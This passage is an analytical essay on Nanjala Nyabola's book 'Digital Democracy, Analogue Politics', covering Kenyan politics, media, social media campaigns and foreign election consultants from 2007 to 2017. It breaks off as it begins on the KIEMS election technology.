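# Nanjala Nyabola's "Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics" (2018): its argument and reception

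## The book, its thesis and the crisis it starts from

*Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics* (2018), by the Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola, examines how the internet changed politics in Kenya between the disputed elections of 2007 and 2017. Zed Books published it in London in November 2018 in the African Arguments series, in association with the International African Institute, the Royal African Society and the World Peace Foundation. Some catalogues give the subtitle as "How the Internet Era is Transforming Politics in Kenya", while others shorten the ending to "Transforming Kenya".

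Nyabola is an independent writer and researcher in Nairobi who works on technology, media and society, according to a profile by the research centre CIPIT, *Nanjala Nyabola* (2025). She took master's degrees in African studies and forced migration at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar, and later earned a law degree at Harvard.

The book grew out of Nyabola's African studies degree. Reading its first page aloud at the University of Oxford in February 2019, she described finishing the course in 2011 frustrated that the reading lists included so much about Africa but nobody she recognised. The Africans in those books were poor, hungry, sick or at war, and their lives seemed to have stopped changing when the Cold War ended. The people she knew included students in Ghana who wanted to trade ideas with engineers elsewhere on the continent, a feminist in Sudan who dressed to annoy the morality police, and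 Kenyans who turned a blog post into a pioneering map of a crisis. When she tried to write about Kenyans' lives online for her master's degree, she was told that these were middle-class concerns.

The book has three parts. Part I, "Analogue politics" (chapters 1 to 4), covers the 2007 election, the Kenyan public sphere and how new media gained influence at the expense of newspapers and broadcasters. (The public sphere, an idea from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, means the places, physical or online, where people debate common affairs and form political opinions.) Part II, "Digital democracy?" (chapters 5 to 8), covers Kenyans on Twitter, public campaigns of sympathy, feminist organising, hate speech and foreign companies that profit from Kenyan politics. Part III, "History not learned from", consists of a chapter on the 2017 election and the conclusion. Nyabola reverses the order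 of her title, covering the politics before the technology, and gives each of the first two parts about eighty pages.

### A collision

In the Institute of Development Studies podcast *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics* (2019), Nyabola said the book "is about a collision" between two sides of one country. The digital side, which foreign magazines like to feature, includes mobile money, home-grown software and citizens organising online. The analogue side consists of those who benefit from the old arrangements and mean to keep them. Nyabola uses "analogue politics" to cover patronage, ethnic mobilisation, control of the press and manipulated elections. Digital democracy is political participation through online platforms. The two sides competed for ten years, and neither won for long.

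Nyabola describes new tools entering an existing power structure, with each changing the other. In chapter 1 she credits the decade with "tremendous social and political changes", including mobile money and a lively technology industry. She told IDS that the people in power saw citizens organising online, decided that this could get out of control, and pushed back. They also found their own uses for the new spaces, which allow "the state to reach deeper into the private lives of citizens", a line from the book quoted in Good Authority's *Digital Democracy delivers a powerful read on politics and social media*.

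Nyabola opens the introduction with a small example of this, which Quartz also published as an excerpt, *What the collapse of a major bank says...* On the night of 3 April 2016, a rumour spread through WhatsApp groups that Chase Bank, a mid-sized Kenyan lender, was in trouble. Two days later, a well-known Twitter user alleged a large fraud there. The bank denied everything, but two days after that it was in receivership, and the central bank partly blamed "inaccurate social media reports". Prominent social media users replied that banks collapse because of fraud, not tweets.

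Nyabola does not fully side with either. Chase had lent most of its money to its own staff and directors on easy terms and would probably have failed anyway, but without social media it might not have failed in two days. An accurate account of the collapse has to include both the bank's offline weakness and the speed that social media added.

### Technology as a cure

Nyabola opposes the view that supplying technology improves development and politics more or less by itself. People had reasons to hold this view. In 1982 the Kenyan government banned computers from public offices, but a generation later the country had M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone, and Ushahidi, a platform that maps crisis reports from the public. Nyabola herself put mobile money transactions in 2016 at about a third of Kenya's GDP. *Digital Kenya*, a book on the country's start-ups and policymakers, describes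 a revolution that is "empowering ordinary citizens and reshaping their communities and lifestyles".

People also had political hopes for the technology. From the mid-2000s, according to The Citizen's *Digital democracy still a long way off in Africa*, they hoped that "liberation technology" would strengthen democracy across the continent. There was some basis for this. A phone lets people speak in public without permission from an editor or a minister, and a machine that sends results straight from the polling station ought to leave fewer people able to change them. The Kenyan state had its own stake in the idea. Nyabola (2024) observes in *Ngugi and Mazrui in Digitalization Policy* that the government has explicitly linked digitalisation to its development ambitions.

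Nyabola objects that the optimists leave out the people who design and use a technology and, above all, the state. According to Priyanka deSouza's (2018) *Book Review* for the London School of Economics, the book mainly faults earlier writing on "tech in Africa" for treating the state as if it had no will of its own.

At Oxford, Nyabola illustrated the point with an example from a job in Madagascar. Savings clubs are common there. Each member pays in, say, ten dollars a month, and one member takes the whole pot each month. Her organisation won a large grant to move the clubs onto mobile money. But mobile money works by text, and many of the members could not read. The developers had also written the apps in English, and they thought of translating them into French, which even fewer people could read. The members wanted Malagasy, and nobody wanted to use the system.

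This is one anecdote, and a defender of such projects could fairly answer that the design was bad and that a version in Malagasy with a voice menu might have worked. That answer is harder to give for Kenya, where people adopted mobile money in enormous numbers, so the problem can't be that the tools never suited the users. Nyabola attributes the problem to people who profit from corruption and manipulated elections, and better software does not remove them.

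### One country, ten years

Nyabola told the Oxford audience that three ideas had guided the research: agency, change and connection.

By agency, Nyabola means that a conversation about technology in Africa should start with Africans and look beyond the handful of men who run for president. Kenya has more than forty ethnic groups, but accounts of its politics tend to dwell on the Kikuyu and the Luo, because the best-known leaders come from them, and to treat everyone else as spectators. Women get even less attention. Nyabola once worked for an organisation that published a book after each election, and she remembered the formula as a dozen chapters by men about men, then a gender chapter about one famous woman. She therefore asks throughout the book what Kenyan politics looks like when the person at the centre is not a man. Her emphasis on agency also limits what she claims for the internet.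 She said that people, not social media, cause revolutions.

The book covers a fixed period in order to show change. Election observers who arrive a few weeks before a vote see few women on the ballot and recommend training, having missed the party nominations months earlier, when rivals forced women out of the race through beatings, bribery or cheating. Someone who follows one society for ten years has a chance of seeing those earlier events. The period also suits the subject because M-Pesa and Twitter both arrived in Kenya around the time of the 2007 election. Nyabola calls the years from that vote to the one in 2017 the country's "first digital decade". She wrote the last chapter just after the 2017 election and admits that it is less hopeful than the early ones.

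Nyabola presents Kenyan politics as connected to the rest of the world, which challenges the habit of treating African politics as isolated and driven by ancient hatreds. Kenyans argue on platforms that American companies built without them in mind, and foreign consultants have worked on Kenyan campaigns. She adds that these developments matter in Kenya for their own sake, whether or not they later appear in the West.

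Nyabola's publisher would have preferred a book about Africa, but she insisted on Kenya because existing work on technology and politics came mostly in edited collections that covered the continent and could not go deep. If she is right that electoral politics shaped Kenya's digital change "much more so than in similarly situated countries", a drawback of this focus is that the Kenyan pattern may not apply elsewhere.

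### From one-party rule to the crisis of 2007

Kenya had several parties at independence in 1963, but soon only one remained. President Jomo Kenyatta fell out with his vice-president, Jaramogi Oginga Odinga, and a ban on Odinga's new party left the country without an opposition party. Daniel arap Moi, who took over when Kenyatta died in 1978, put the one-party system into law in 1982. After an attempted coup that year, he cracked down on anyone who looked like a rival. Nyabola writes that between 1986 and 1992 thousands of Kenyans who organised against the regime were arrested, tortured or exiled, including many journalists and academics. Moi gave way in December 1991 and allowed other parties, but rigging and killings marked the next two elections, and the state kept majority control of the media.

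Human Rights Watch's *Ballots to Bullets* points to land as the main reason office was worth killing for. British settlers had taken a fifth of the country. After independence, much of the land they gave up went to members of Kenyatta's ethnic group, the Kikuyu, and both Kenyatta and Moi handed out land to win allies. Those in power could take land and public money without fear of the courts, and anyone who lost power suffered for it. Nyabola has these gains in mind when she speaks of people who benefit from keeping things as they are.

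In 2002 the opposition finally united behind one candidate, Mwai Kibaki, who beat Moi's chosen successor, Uhuru Kenyatta, a son of the first president. Kenyans were ecstatic. Kibaki had promised a new constitution within a hundred days, and his coalition had promised to deal with corruption and land-grabbing, but it dropped these promises one after another.

The coalition split over a new constitution. A national conference produced a draft in March 2004 that provided for a strong prime minister, against Kibaki's wishes. Kibaki's allies in parliament watered it down and put the result to a referendum in 2005. The electoral commission assigned a banana as the symbol for yes and an orange for no. After a bitter campaign, with much ethnic mobilisation and many false claims about the draft, no won by 58% to 42%. Raila Odinga, Jaramogi's son, had campaigned for no. He was soon out of the government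 and leading a new party, the Orange Democratic Movement.

A frightened government then turned on the press. *Police raid newspaper* (2006), by the Committee to Protect Journalists, reports that heavily armed, masked police burst into the offices of the *Standard*, Kenya's oldest newspaper, shortly after midnight on 2 March 2006. The company said they burned about 20,000 copies of that day's edition. A similar group raided its television station, KTN. The security minister, John Michuki, told reporters, "If you rattle a snake, you must be prepared to be bitten by it." Nyabola used the snake image in the title of chapter 4.

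The police said that the paper had taken money to print fabricated stories, and denied setting the fire. Three years later the Committee to Protect Journalists wrote in *Mission Journal* that the motive and the people behind the raid were still "murky", and the police commissioner disputed that police had taken part. But a minister had defended the raid in public, and editors understood it as a warning even without knowing the other details.

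Kenyans voted peacefully on 27 December 2007. In *How far to go?*, three press-freedom groups (Reporters Without Borders, International Media Support and Article 19) reconstructed what followed. On the morning of 29 December Odinga led Kibaki by 900,000 votes. By evening the electoral commission put the gap at 38,000. Late the next afternoon its chairman, Samuel Kivuitu, went on live television and read out results that showed Kibaki ahead in many places, while opposition politicians shouted that the figures differed from those announced in the constituencies. Soldiers led Kivuitu into a side room and ordered out every journalist except those from the state broadcaster. A few minutes later Kivuitu declared on screen that Kibaki had won by some 200,000 votes, and half an hour after that Kibaki took the oath.

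Nyabola notes reported turnouts of 109% and 110% in strongholds of both camps. According to the Daily Nation's *Kriegler's verdict on elections*, an official inquiry under the South African judge Johann Kriegler decided that the vote had been conducted too badly for anyone to establish a true result. There is little doubt that there was fraud, but nobody knows who would have won without it.

Two months of violence followed. Human Rights Watch found that police shot demonstrators and that much of the ethnic killing was organised. Around Eldoret, in the Rift Valley, local figures in Odinga's party had called meetings before the vote to urge "war" on Kikuyu residents if Kibaki won. Kikuyu militias took revenge in Naivasha and Nakuru, with money and direction from Kibaki's side. The official commission on the violence counted 1,133 deaths, according to ICTJ's *Truth and Accountability for Kenya*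 (2009). Estimates of how many people fled their homes range from 350,000 to half a million. The killing subsided with a power-sharing deal, brokered by a panel under Kofi Annan on 28 February 2008, that kept Kibaki as president and made Odinga prime minister.

The decisive event in Nyabola's argument is a fax the information ministry sent to newsrooms on the evening of 30 December, ordering them to stop all live coverage. The ministry said people were using the media to incite violence, and the order stood until 4 February. The government's worry had some basis. Callers to one Kalenjin-language station had described other ethnic groups as "settlers" in the Rift Valley, and Nyabola herself told IDS that years of hate speech on local-language radio helped make the violence possible. The European Union's media monitor, however, saw only a few such incidents.

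The ban only partly explains the silence. Stations obeyed it loosely, and editors withheld much of the coverage themselves. On 3 January the two main dailies ran the same front-page editorial, "Save our beloved country", and television stations broadcast a joint prayer. No paper set up a team to find out who had won. Kwendo Opanga, editorial director of the group that owned the *Standard*, told the Reporters Without Borders mission that nobody had stopped journalists from investigating. He said they were afraid of making things worse, with the radio station that had helped to incite the Rwandan genocide in mind. If anything, this strengthens Nyabola's case, because readers who saw their newspapers avoid the story would take longer to return than a government would take to lift a ban.

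Meanwhile, rumours spread by text message and word of mouth. Kenyans at home and abroad looked for news online. Drawing on the book, deSouza writes that blogs that had never covered politics filled with furious arguments about it.

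## The case that the internet gave Kenyans a political voice

Many Kenyans kept reading blogs, rather than relying only on newspapers, after the ban on live coverage ended in February 2008. In her more hopeful chapters, Nyabola explains why, and why she thinks the internet went on to give a voice to people who had never had one.

Her argument begins with the public sphere. According to deSouza, Nyabola follows Habermas in holding that a country works out its ideas and its story about itself by talking, so it matters who gets to talk and whether anyone listens. Men dominate Kenya's formal politics, but people also form opinions in many other settings, each with its own social and cultural boundaries. The news media matter so much in this account because they can carry an opinion from one setting to the others.

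Nyabola argues that Kenya's press did this badly because of who owned and funded it. She calls the problem media capture, meaning that the state, or owners and advertisers with political interests, control what journalists publish. The state held shares in news companies, and the press relied on state advertising. DeSouza summarizes the result as a middle-class story of nation-building that left out how most Kenyans live.

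Like money, loyalty and the law could lead editors to censor themselves without a minister's instruction. *Colouring inside the Politically Personal*, a review in The Republic, says that the *Daily Nation* had been close to the opposition under Moi and found it hard to criticise the same people once they governed. Nyabola told an audience at the University of Oxford about a December 2015 act that threatened media houses with a fine of five million shillings (about $50,000) for publishing election results the electoral commission had not verified.

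In her IDS interview, Nyabola said that the internet has a "surrogate function" in every society, by which she means that people use it for whatever their own society lacks, such as a way to meet, a way to mobilise or a place to resist. In Kenya the press had withdrawn from public debate, so people went online to have the debate.

Kenyans also found one another online. Nyabola's example is a court case, under way when she spoke, against the section of the penal code that punishes homosexual acts with up to 14 years in prison. The traditional media hardly covered it, and she thought any coverage would have been only about whether homosexuality was immoral. Online, the people behind the case could talk about rights and dignity. Nyabola also says that people could gather across ethnic lines because the foreign-built software does not account for Kenya's ethnic groups.

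Online discussion may still be a poor surrogate for discussion in person. *The limits of publicity*, a study of political discussion in Mombasa, examines whether talk on Facebook contributes as much to politics as talk at a face-to-face gathering, and finds "cause for concern". Nyabola's account explains why Kenyans wanted somewhere else to argue, but whether their arguments had any effect depends on the cases.

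### What the depositors knew

Nyabola concludes that bad lending caused Chase Bank's collapse in April 2016 and that social media sped it up. The details in the Quartz excerpt are also relevant to who has access to information.

The tweet of 5 April alleged that nearly 15 billion shillings was missing from the bank's books. Readers demanded evidence in all 14 replies, and some invited the bank to sue. The bank described itself in a statement as "strong, sound and transparent", and soon afterwards the central bank froze every account.

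For most customers the tweet was the first sign of trouble. Some Facebook posts alleged that large depositors had heard earlier and taken their money out. If that is true, social media gave small savers, two days before the bank failed, a warning that better-connected people already had. But small savers had no way of checking the warning, and the official statements were no more reliable. Those who responded by withdrawing their money helped to bring the bank down, which hurt the remaining customers.

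Bloggers friendly to the government then promoted the hashtag #IStandWithChaseBank, urging people to keep their deposits in the bank as a patriotic act. Nyabola dismisses this appeal, asking whether it would be more patriotic to make the directors answer to people who stood to lose their homes and savings.

### Kenyans on Twitter

Nyabola concentrates on Twitter because anyone can read and answer a post there, while discussions on Facebook tend to stay among friends. Kenyan users of Twitter call themselves Kenyans on Twitter, or #KOT, a loose community whose members gather around whatever has annoyed or amused them that day. Users with large followings, whom she calls super users, strongly influence which subjects spread.

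The community became known for correcting foreigners. In March 2012 a grenade attack at a Nairobi bus terminal killed six people, and CNN presented the story under the banner "Violence in Kenya". Many Kenyans felt that the banner recalled the coverage of 2008 and made the victims of an attack look like the perpetrators. They sent the network facts, jokes and insults under the hashtag #SomeoneTellCNN until it trended worldwide. The correspondent, David McKenzie, apologised on Twitter, saying that his report had been accurate but the banner had not.

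Kenyans used the hashtag again in July 2015, when CNN described Kenya as a "hotbed of terror" just before Barack Obama visited. They replied with photographs of their cities and remarks about American gun violence. CNN changed the headline, and a senior executive later flew to Nairobi to apologise to President Uhuru Kenyatta.

By then the government had joined in. Its security minister had called the report propaganda, and Kenya had suspended a $1 million advertising contract with CNN. Nobody can say how much of the second apology was due to the tweets and how much to the contract. The campaign shows that Kenyans could challenge a powerful broadcaster, but it is weak evidence that they could challenge their own government, which wanted the same thing. Kenyan Twitter users were also sometimes wrong. In 2015 they fought online with Zimbabweans over an insult attributed to Robert Mugabe that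 came from a satirical website.

According to Good Authority's account of the book, people used Twitter to coordinate emergency services during the 2013 attack on Nairobi's Westgate shopping mall. After gunmen attacked Garissa University in 2015, users disputed the government's explanation of why help had taken so long. A photograph that spread from Instagram showed a helicopter that should have been available to the police but had been flying a police official's daughter to a resort city.

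Nyabola sees public shaming as an effective tactic in its own right. "Individuals with a basic sense of decency can't ignore such criticism," she writes. Offline campaigning is slow and thankless, and embarrassing an official can get them to act sooner. According to The Republic, she gives the tactic three limits: many people are not online to take part, a complaint usually needs a super user to pick it up, and the official must have a conscience. The last condition is doubtful for the politicians she describes in the first half of the book.

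### Old habits on new platforms

Much of this had older precedents. Duncan Green (2019), reviewing the book for Oxfam, picks out two of Nyabola's parallels. Kenyans who tweet at a leader are updating an old form of appeal that opens with the Swahili words *naomba serikali*, "I request the government". Online crowdfunding continues *harambee*, the custom of community events where people help a neighbour with school fees or a funeral.

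The parallels support her case. If Kenyans used the platforms for things they already did, nobody needed to teach them digital citizenship. The Madagascan savings clubs, where the tool came first, are a useful contrast. But the first habit, asking the government for favours, is a humble one, because the person asking accepts that the government may refuse. Twitter adds an audience, which makes refusal more embarrassing.

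Nyabola's example of crowdfunding is #Jadudi, an appeal to pay for a young man's medical treatment. The Republic's reviewer calls it the best crowdfunding campaign in Kenya. Good Authority says such appeals succeeded so quickly because of mobile money, which let readers moved by a post send money immediately from the same phone. A hashtag can also reach strangers, whereas a traditional harambee draws mainly on people who know the family.

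An earlier hashtag appeal raised almost all its money after organisations with staff, publicity and a national reach joined it. In July 2011, as drought spread, a digital marketer named Ahmed Salim asked his Twitter followers to donate the price of a meal. After a week he had 140,880 shillings from 172 people. The Kenya Red Cross then adopted the idea, with the phone company Safaricom and the bank KCB as partners, and renamed it Kenyans for Kenya. The renamed campaign raised more than 677 million shillings, nearly five thousand times as much.

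### Feminists and the cases they took up

The longest chapter in Part II is about feminists, and Nyabola told IDS that their organising online was her favourite thing to witness in recent years. Kenya already had women's organisations, but she thinks the political system had captured them much as it captured the press. The leader of the largest, Maendeleo Ya Wanawake, said on television that she left her feminism at the front door and went in as a wife and mother. Radical feminists reject the idea that a woman must choose between the two, but they had little chance to say so in the press.

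#MyDressMyChoice gave them a national subject. In November 2014 men in Nairobi attacked and stripped a woman whose clothes they called indecent. Women protested under the hashtag, and on 17 November they marched through the capital to demand justice for her. The campaign turned what the attackers had presented as a matter of decency into an argument about women's right to go about a city unmolested.

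Human Rights Watch's *Who Cares About Kenyan Women* (2019) describes how women returned to social media and the streets on International Women's Day in 2019, under #TotalShutDownKe, after reports that partners had killed dozens of women that year. Other Kenyans blamed them for the crimes and bullied them online. A founder of Feminists in Kenya, a group that grew out of that protest, told The Republic (2024) that the internet had been "a double-edged sword" because it had brought feminists allies but had also spread material that was radicalising men.

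The chapter also follows three cases of violence against women far from the capital. Nyabola argues that without social media they would probably have been lost in a justice system that struggles to help victims. In one case, Khadija, a 16-year-old in Mandera County in the far north-east, was beaten unconscious and burnt by her much older husband in January 2015. Neighbours had known about the beatings and done nothing, according to HapaKenya's *Does local culture promote gender based violence* (2015). The #JusticeForKhadija campaign took up her case that May, and the Amref Flying Doctors flew her to Nairobi for treatment, as The Standard's *Burn victim, 16, airlifted to Nairobi for treatment* reported.

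However, the case came to light through Maendeleo Ya Wanawake rather than Twitter. It stayed secret until someone close to the family told one of the organisation's officials, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Chief Risks Jail Time for Protecting Man Who Burnt Minor Wife*. The online campaign therefore depended on an organisation that Nyabola presents as captured. The police opened an inquiry, but the husband had fled. By the following January, Khadija needed more surgery and could not pay for it, according to the activist Wanjeri Nderu's article in The Star, *Elders ill suited to punish gender crime* (2016).

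Nderu was writing about another campaign, #JusticeForFatuma. In the early hours of 7 January 2016 Fatuma Ibrahim, a mother of four from Wajir County, arrived in hospital with a blade lodged in her face. She said her husband had stabbed her the evening before, but he denied it. Photographs spread online, and Amref flew her to Nairobi that night. Prosecutors announced on Twitter that her husband had appeared in court, according to The Peninsula. Nation's *Woman stabbed in cheek leaves hospital as husband faces justice* reports that Amref wrote off its bill of about a million shillings, and that a member of parliament and well-wishers paid the hospital.

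Campaigners feared that elders would settle the case privately under *maslaha*, a customary process in which the attacker's side pays compensation. Nderu wrote that the settlement could be a few goats and an order for Fatuma to return to her husband. The member of parliament promised that the case would stay in court. Kenyans on Twitter had got Fatuma onto an aeroplane, but then moved on to something else. Nderu believed that they had saved her life, but asked who would look after her now.

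The clearest evidence that online pressure could influence the courts is an earlier case in Busia County. In June 2013 six men raped a 16-year-old, known in the press as Liz, and threw her into a pit latrine. Villagers marched three of them to a police camp, where officers made them cut the grass and let them go, as Nation's *The power of digital media in advancing girls' rights* recounts. The case would normally have ended there, but #JusticeForLiz and an online petition drew support from millions of people around the world. A trial began in 2014, and the next April a court sentenced three men to 15 years, according to WGBH's *After Global Protests, Kenyan Court Sentences 3 Men Who Raped Teen* (2015). The police had already treated the matter as settled, so it is hard to see what besides the outcry changed the result.

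The We Are 52% campaign wanted Kenya to follow its constitutional rule that no more than two-thirds of the members of an elected or appointed public body may be of the same gender. Parliament had never met the rule. Feminists started a hashtag named after women's share of the population, held meetings and lobbied the state. Nyabola likes the campaign because its members demanded what the constitution already promised instead of asking for an extra seat as a favour. In 2019 she told IDS that the legislature, the judiciary and the senior executive were all still in breach. The politicians the campaign was trying to shame would have had to give up seats.

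### "Middle-class concerns"

Nyabola's own figures partly support the teachers who dismissed her subject as a middle-class concern. She told her Oxford audience that 79% of tweets sent in Kenya are in English and that most users are in Nairobi, with Mombasa a distant second. In the book she calls the country's Twitter community "overwhelmingly urban, educated and highly localized". Many other Kenyans lack electricity, an internet connection or the skills to use one.

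Drawing on the book, deSouza and Green both give a total of one million Twitter users in Kenya, about 2% of a population of around 50 million. For WhatsApp, deSouza reports ten million users and Green 12 million. By either figure, WhatsApp had at least ten times as many users as Twitter, the platform Nyabola gives most attention. Green also reports 7.1 million users for Facebook and four million for Instagram.

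She has two replies. One concerns who these users are and how they connect to everyone else. Tweets also reach people who aren't on Twitter, because Kenyan newspapers regularly quote them and broadcasters read them out, in a country where 78% of households have a radio. Green makes a related point, that people online are a broader and younger group than the old men who dominate conventional politics. A debate among a million people is still an advance on one among a few hundred.

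Her other reply is to look for outliers. She mentions a chief in Nakuru who calls public meetings through WhatsApp, and people in Wajir who used Twitter to alert the national human rights commission to possible mass graves outside their town. These examples show that people far from Nairobi's middle class can use the tools effectively, but not how many do.

Good Authority argues that the chapter on violence against women answers the objection, since Twitter led to real help for people who were neither urban nor middle class. They did get help, but Fatuma Ibrahim spoke neither English nor Swahili and told her story to reporters through an interpreter. Strangers in Nairobi chose her case for a hashtag, and they might have chosen another. Khadija and Fatuma gained advocates, which probably helped them more than a Twitter account would have, but that is not the same as having a voice. The feminists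 are stronger evidence for Nyabola's claim because they were mostly speaking for themselves.

Nyabola argues that speaking online is not enough. She writes that "a hashtag is no more a movement than a pencil was" before the digital age, and that an online movement with no offline part will often end as noise. In an interview with Five Books, the political scientist Mohammad Amir Anwar quotes her line that "what is possible online is dependent on what exists offline". Liz's supporters could ask for a trial because Kenya had courts able to hold one. We Are 52% had a constitution on its side and members willing to lobby in person, but it still needed a parliament prepared to obey the law.

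## The case that established power absorbed the new tools

Politicians could use the same platforms that carried #JusticeForLiz, and they had more money to spend on them. Nyabola's darker chapters follow what people in power did online, and part of that history begins with radio.

### Ethnicity, from radio to WhatsApp

Kenya once had a single national broadcaster, which used English and Swahili. Nyabola told IDS that the country then went to 178 radio stations in many languages, and that the regulator could not listen to them all. Some stations broadcast hate speech for years before the 2007 election. The International Criminal Court charged a radio presenter over the violence that followed, but the case ended without a verdict.

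Nyabola's explanation is partly commercial. Stations depend on advertising, and one way to keep an audience for advertisers is to tell listeners that they have qualities other ethnic groups lack. Over time, listeners to such a station hear mostly from people who already agree with them.

Nyabola thinks WhatsApp and Facebook repeat the pattern. People pass unchecked stories to friends who share their views, some of them from websites built to look like news outlets. WhatsApp worries her most because outsiders can't see what circulates there. On Twitter, anyone can answer a false claim about the Luo, but a closed WhatsApp group may have no Luo member to object. Green also highlights her point that fake news is a digital version of the rumours politicians have always spread at election time.

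She concludes that "social media has paradoxically both reinforced and undermined ethnic identities in Kenya". The undermining happened largely on Twitter, where strangers from different ethnic groups met to argue about a bank or a broadcaster. Private groups on the same phones could still reinforce those identities, as the radio stations had.

Social media gave ethnic hostility another channel, but in 2017 much of it still spread through older ones. According to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Final Report Republic of Kenya General Elections 2017* (2018), the radio station Kameme promoted President Uhuru Kenyatta's Jubilee Party and attacked the opposition, while Ramogi and two other local-language stations leaned towards his rival, Raila Odinga. In Thika, observers saw printed leaflets that gave Luo residents 48 hours to leave. By the end of September, a national commission was investigating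 more than 300 hate speech cases, and most of the examples the observers describe are politicians speaking at rallies.

### Paid persuasion

Before the August 2017 vote, an anonymous campaign called "The Real Raila" warned that Kenya would fall into anarchy if Odinga won. It used slick YouTube videos, Facebook pages and images that spread on WhatsApp. Nyabola described the campaign in a March 2018 article for The Nation, *In Kenya, Election Manipulation Is a Matter of Life and Death*. The videos called Odinga "Lord of war" and "Lord of poverty", and one came from Harris Media, a company in Texas. Somebody had also influenced Google's results so that a search for Odinga could lead first to a site attacking him.

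The targeting troubles Nyabola most. Facebook infers people's preferences from the pages they like and the advertisements they click, and sells access to the groups it identifies. A campaign can therefore frighten some voters with claims that others don't see and so can't dispute. A highly educated friend of hers believed, from things she had seen online, that Odinga meant to massacre her ethnic group. Nyabola saw none of this material until she went looking for it as a researcher.

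Nyabola told IDS that governments in trouble start or encourage a harmless hashtag to change the subject. Her example is "Githeri Man", a voter photographed in the queue eating githeri, a dish of maize and beans, out of a bag. He became a celebrity and received a national honour. She says people then stopped asking about ballot stuffing and about the election technology manager who was murdered days before the vote. The timing suited the government, but a funny photograph can spread without official help, and she gives no direct evidence that officials promoted this one.

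Cambridge Analytica, the British firm that became notorious in 2018 for using Facebook data in American politics, had worked in Kenya since 2013. Nyabola told her University of Oxford audience that the firm surveyed 47,000 Kenyans that year to learn what they responded to, then drew up a strategy for Kenyatta's successful campaign. She writes in The Nation that Jubilee paid the firm $6 million for the 2017 campaign, a figure she credits to the campaign group Privacy International. She compares this with a local estimate that a presidential candidate spends $5 million on an entire campaign.

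Mark Turnbull, one of the firm's managing directors, told undercover reporters from Britain's Channel 4 that it had handled "the branding, the speeches…all of it". Its day-to-day work is much less clear. Global Voices' *Data and Democracy* (2017) noted soon after the election that the firm's specific tactics were not entirely known.

Odinga's opposition coalition also paid for help, hiring the American data firm Aristotle, whose chief executive was arrested in Nairobi and deported days before the vote.

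### Tried in Africa first

Nyabola argues that consultants tested these methods in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa before using them in the Brexit referendum and the American election of 2016. At Oxford, she objected to a newspaper headline about Russians perfecting online interference in 2016 and other countries catching it afterwards. deSouza concludes that the later scandals might have been averted if the world had paid attention to Kenya in 2013.

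The claim that Cambridge Analytica worked in Africa first is well supported. It was in Kenya in 2013 and in Nigeria in 2015, where its advertisements warned of sharia law and violence if Muhammadu Buhari won. But the order of the contracts is not enough to show that Africa was a laboratory for the particular techniques used in 2016. A survey of 47,000 people is large but ordinary opinion research, and it does not establish that the firm was already targeting Kenyans through their Facebook data.

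Nyabola uses "digital colonialism" to mean that foreign companies profit from Kenyans' data and politics without having to answer to Kenyans, an idea that doesn't depend on who came first. Kenya had no data protection law in 2017. OT Morpho, the French firm that handled digital parts of that year's election, kept a copy of the voter register as its own property. Nyabola told IDS that if a foreign consultant's campaign got someone killed, no legal framework would hold the company responsible.

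Nyabola does not think this is inevitable. Germany made Facebook moderate German content inside Germany and made Twitter hide Nazi imagery from German users. Ethiopia had one moderator for Facebook posts in Amharic, and she lived abroad. The companies give way to governments with enough leverage, so part of the problem is that African governments either lack that leverage or have not used it for their citizens.

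Nyabola also points out in The Nation that Kenyan politicians chose to hire these firms, and that "it wasn't a foreign company that delivered a faulty election".

### How much did the consultants change?

In *Claims about Cambridge Analytica's role in Africa*, published in The Conversation in March 2018, three British academics, Gabrielle Lynch, Justin Willis and Nic Cheeseman, argue that the firm probably achieved less than it claimed and that its boasts had led people to exaggerate its impact. In Nigeria, wealthy supporters of President Goodluck Jonathan had hired it to keep him in power, but he lost the election.

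They had also tested for targeting before the Kenyan election by setting up several Facebook profiles with different backgrounds and comparing the political advertisements each received. All of them got the same negative message about Odinga. This directly contradicts Nyabola's account and is better evidence than one friend's experience, but it is not conclusive. Profiles created for research have little history of likes and clicks for advertisers to use, and they would not show what friends sent each other on WhatsApp.

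Their other arguments do not depend on the test. Most Kenyans were not on Facebook, and surveys showed that Kenyans got their news mainly from radio and distrusted social media. Nyabola's own figures support this, with 5 million Kenyans on Facebook against more than 19 million registered voters. The message was not new either, since in 2007 Odinga's opponents handed out flyers with his head on the body of Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator. Kenyan candidates also win support by giving money at funerals, helping to build churches and paying school fees, which no advertising firm can do for them.

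A Daily Nation commentary, *The big Cambridge Analytica lie in Kenya's 2013 and 2017 elections*, likewise called the firm "overrated". The scholar Vito Laterza disagreed in *Cambridge Analytica, African Elections and Western Double Standards*, accusing the three academics of playing down foreign meddling and treating worrying evidence as business as usual. He cites Turnbull's recorded boasts, but the two sides disagree about whether to believe Turnbull, who was a salesman.

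Nyabola can accept most of the sceptics' case. If Kenyan leaders already knew how to frighten voters along ethnic lines, the consultants were serving analogue politics, as she argues. The sceptics' case does weaken the stronger claim that targeted data changed the way many Kenyans voted, though nobody could settle that from public records. EU Election Observation Mission staff heard claims that both campaigns used data mining, but they could not tell who had paid for what because Kenya had no data protection law and no working rules on campaign finance.

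### Laws against talking

The state moved faster to control what Kenyans published than to control what companies did with their data. Nyabola counts the 2015 fine for publishing unverified election results among the reasons the press was timid in 2017. Before the August vote, the government and the media regulator warned journalists to release only the official results. Observers saw the media comply, relying on the electoral commission's figures instead of scrutinising the tallying centres.

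Guidelines issued in July 2017 required "honesty and accuracy" in political messages on social media and obliged service providers to remove "undesirable political content", a phrase that could cover almost anything. The Cybercrimes Act followed in 2018. In a passage quoted by Good Authority, Nyabola writes that the authorities used the Act largely "to threaten bloggers and netizens" who criticised the state. The Act was months old when the book appeared, so she was describing its first uses.

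The government's control had limits. Many Kenyans feared that it would shut down the internet in 2017, as Uganda had blocked Facebook and WhatsApp the year before, but it never did. Nyabola suspects that too many public services had moved online by then. In November the regulator ordered broadcasters to stop live coverage of political events, much as the information ministry had done ten years earlier. This time the order had no legal basis, and some stations refused at once.

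### What KIEMS was meant to do

The 2017 election is the book's central test, because the state had bought technology to stop a repeat of 2007. People still voted on paper, but the Kenya Integrated Election Management System (KIEMS), a set of tablets and software, identified them by their fingerprints and sent in the results.

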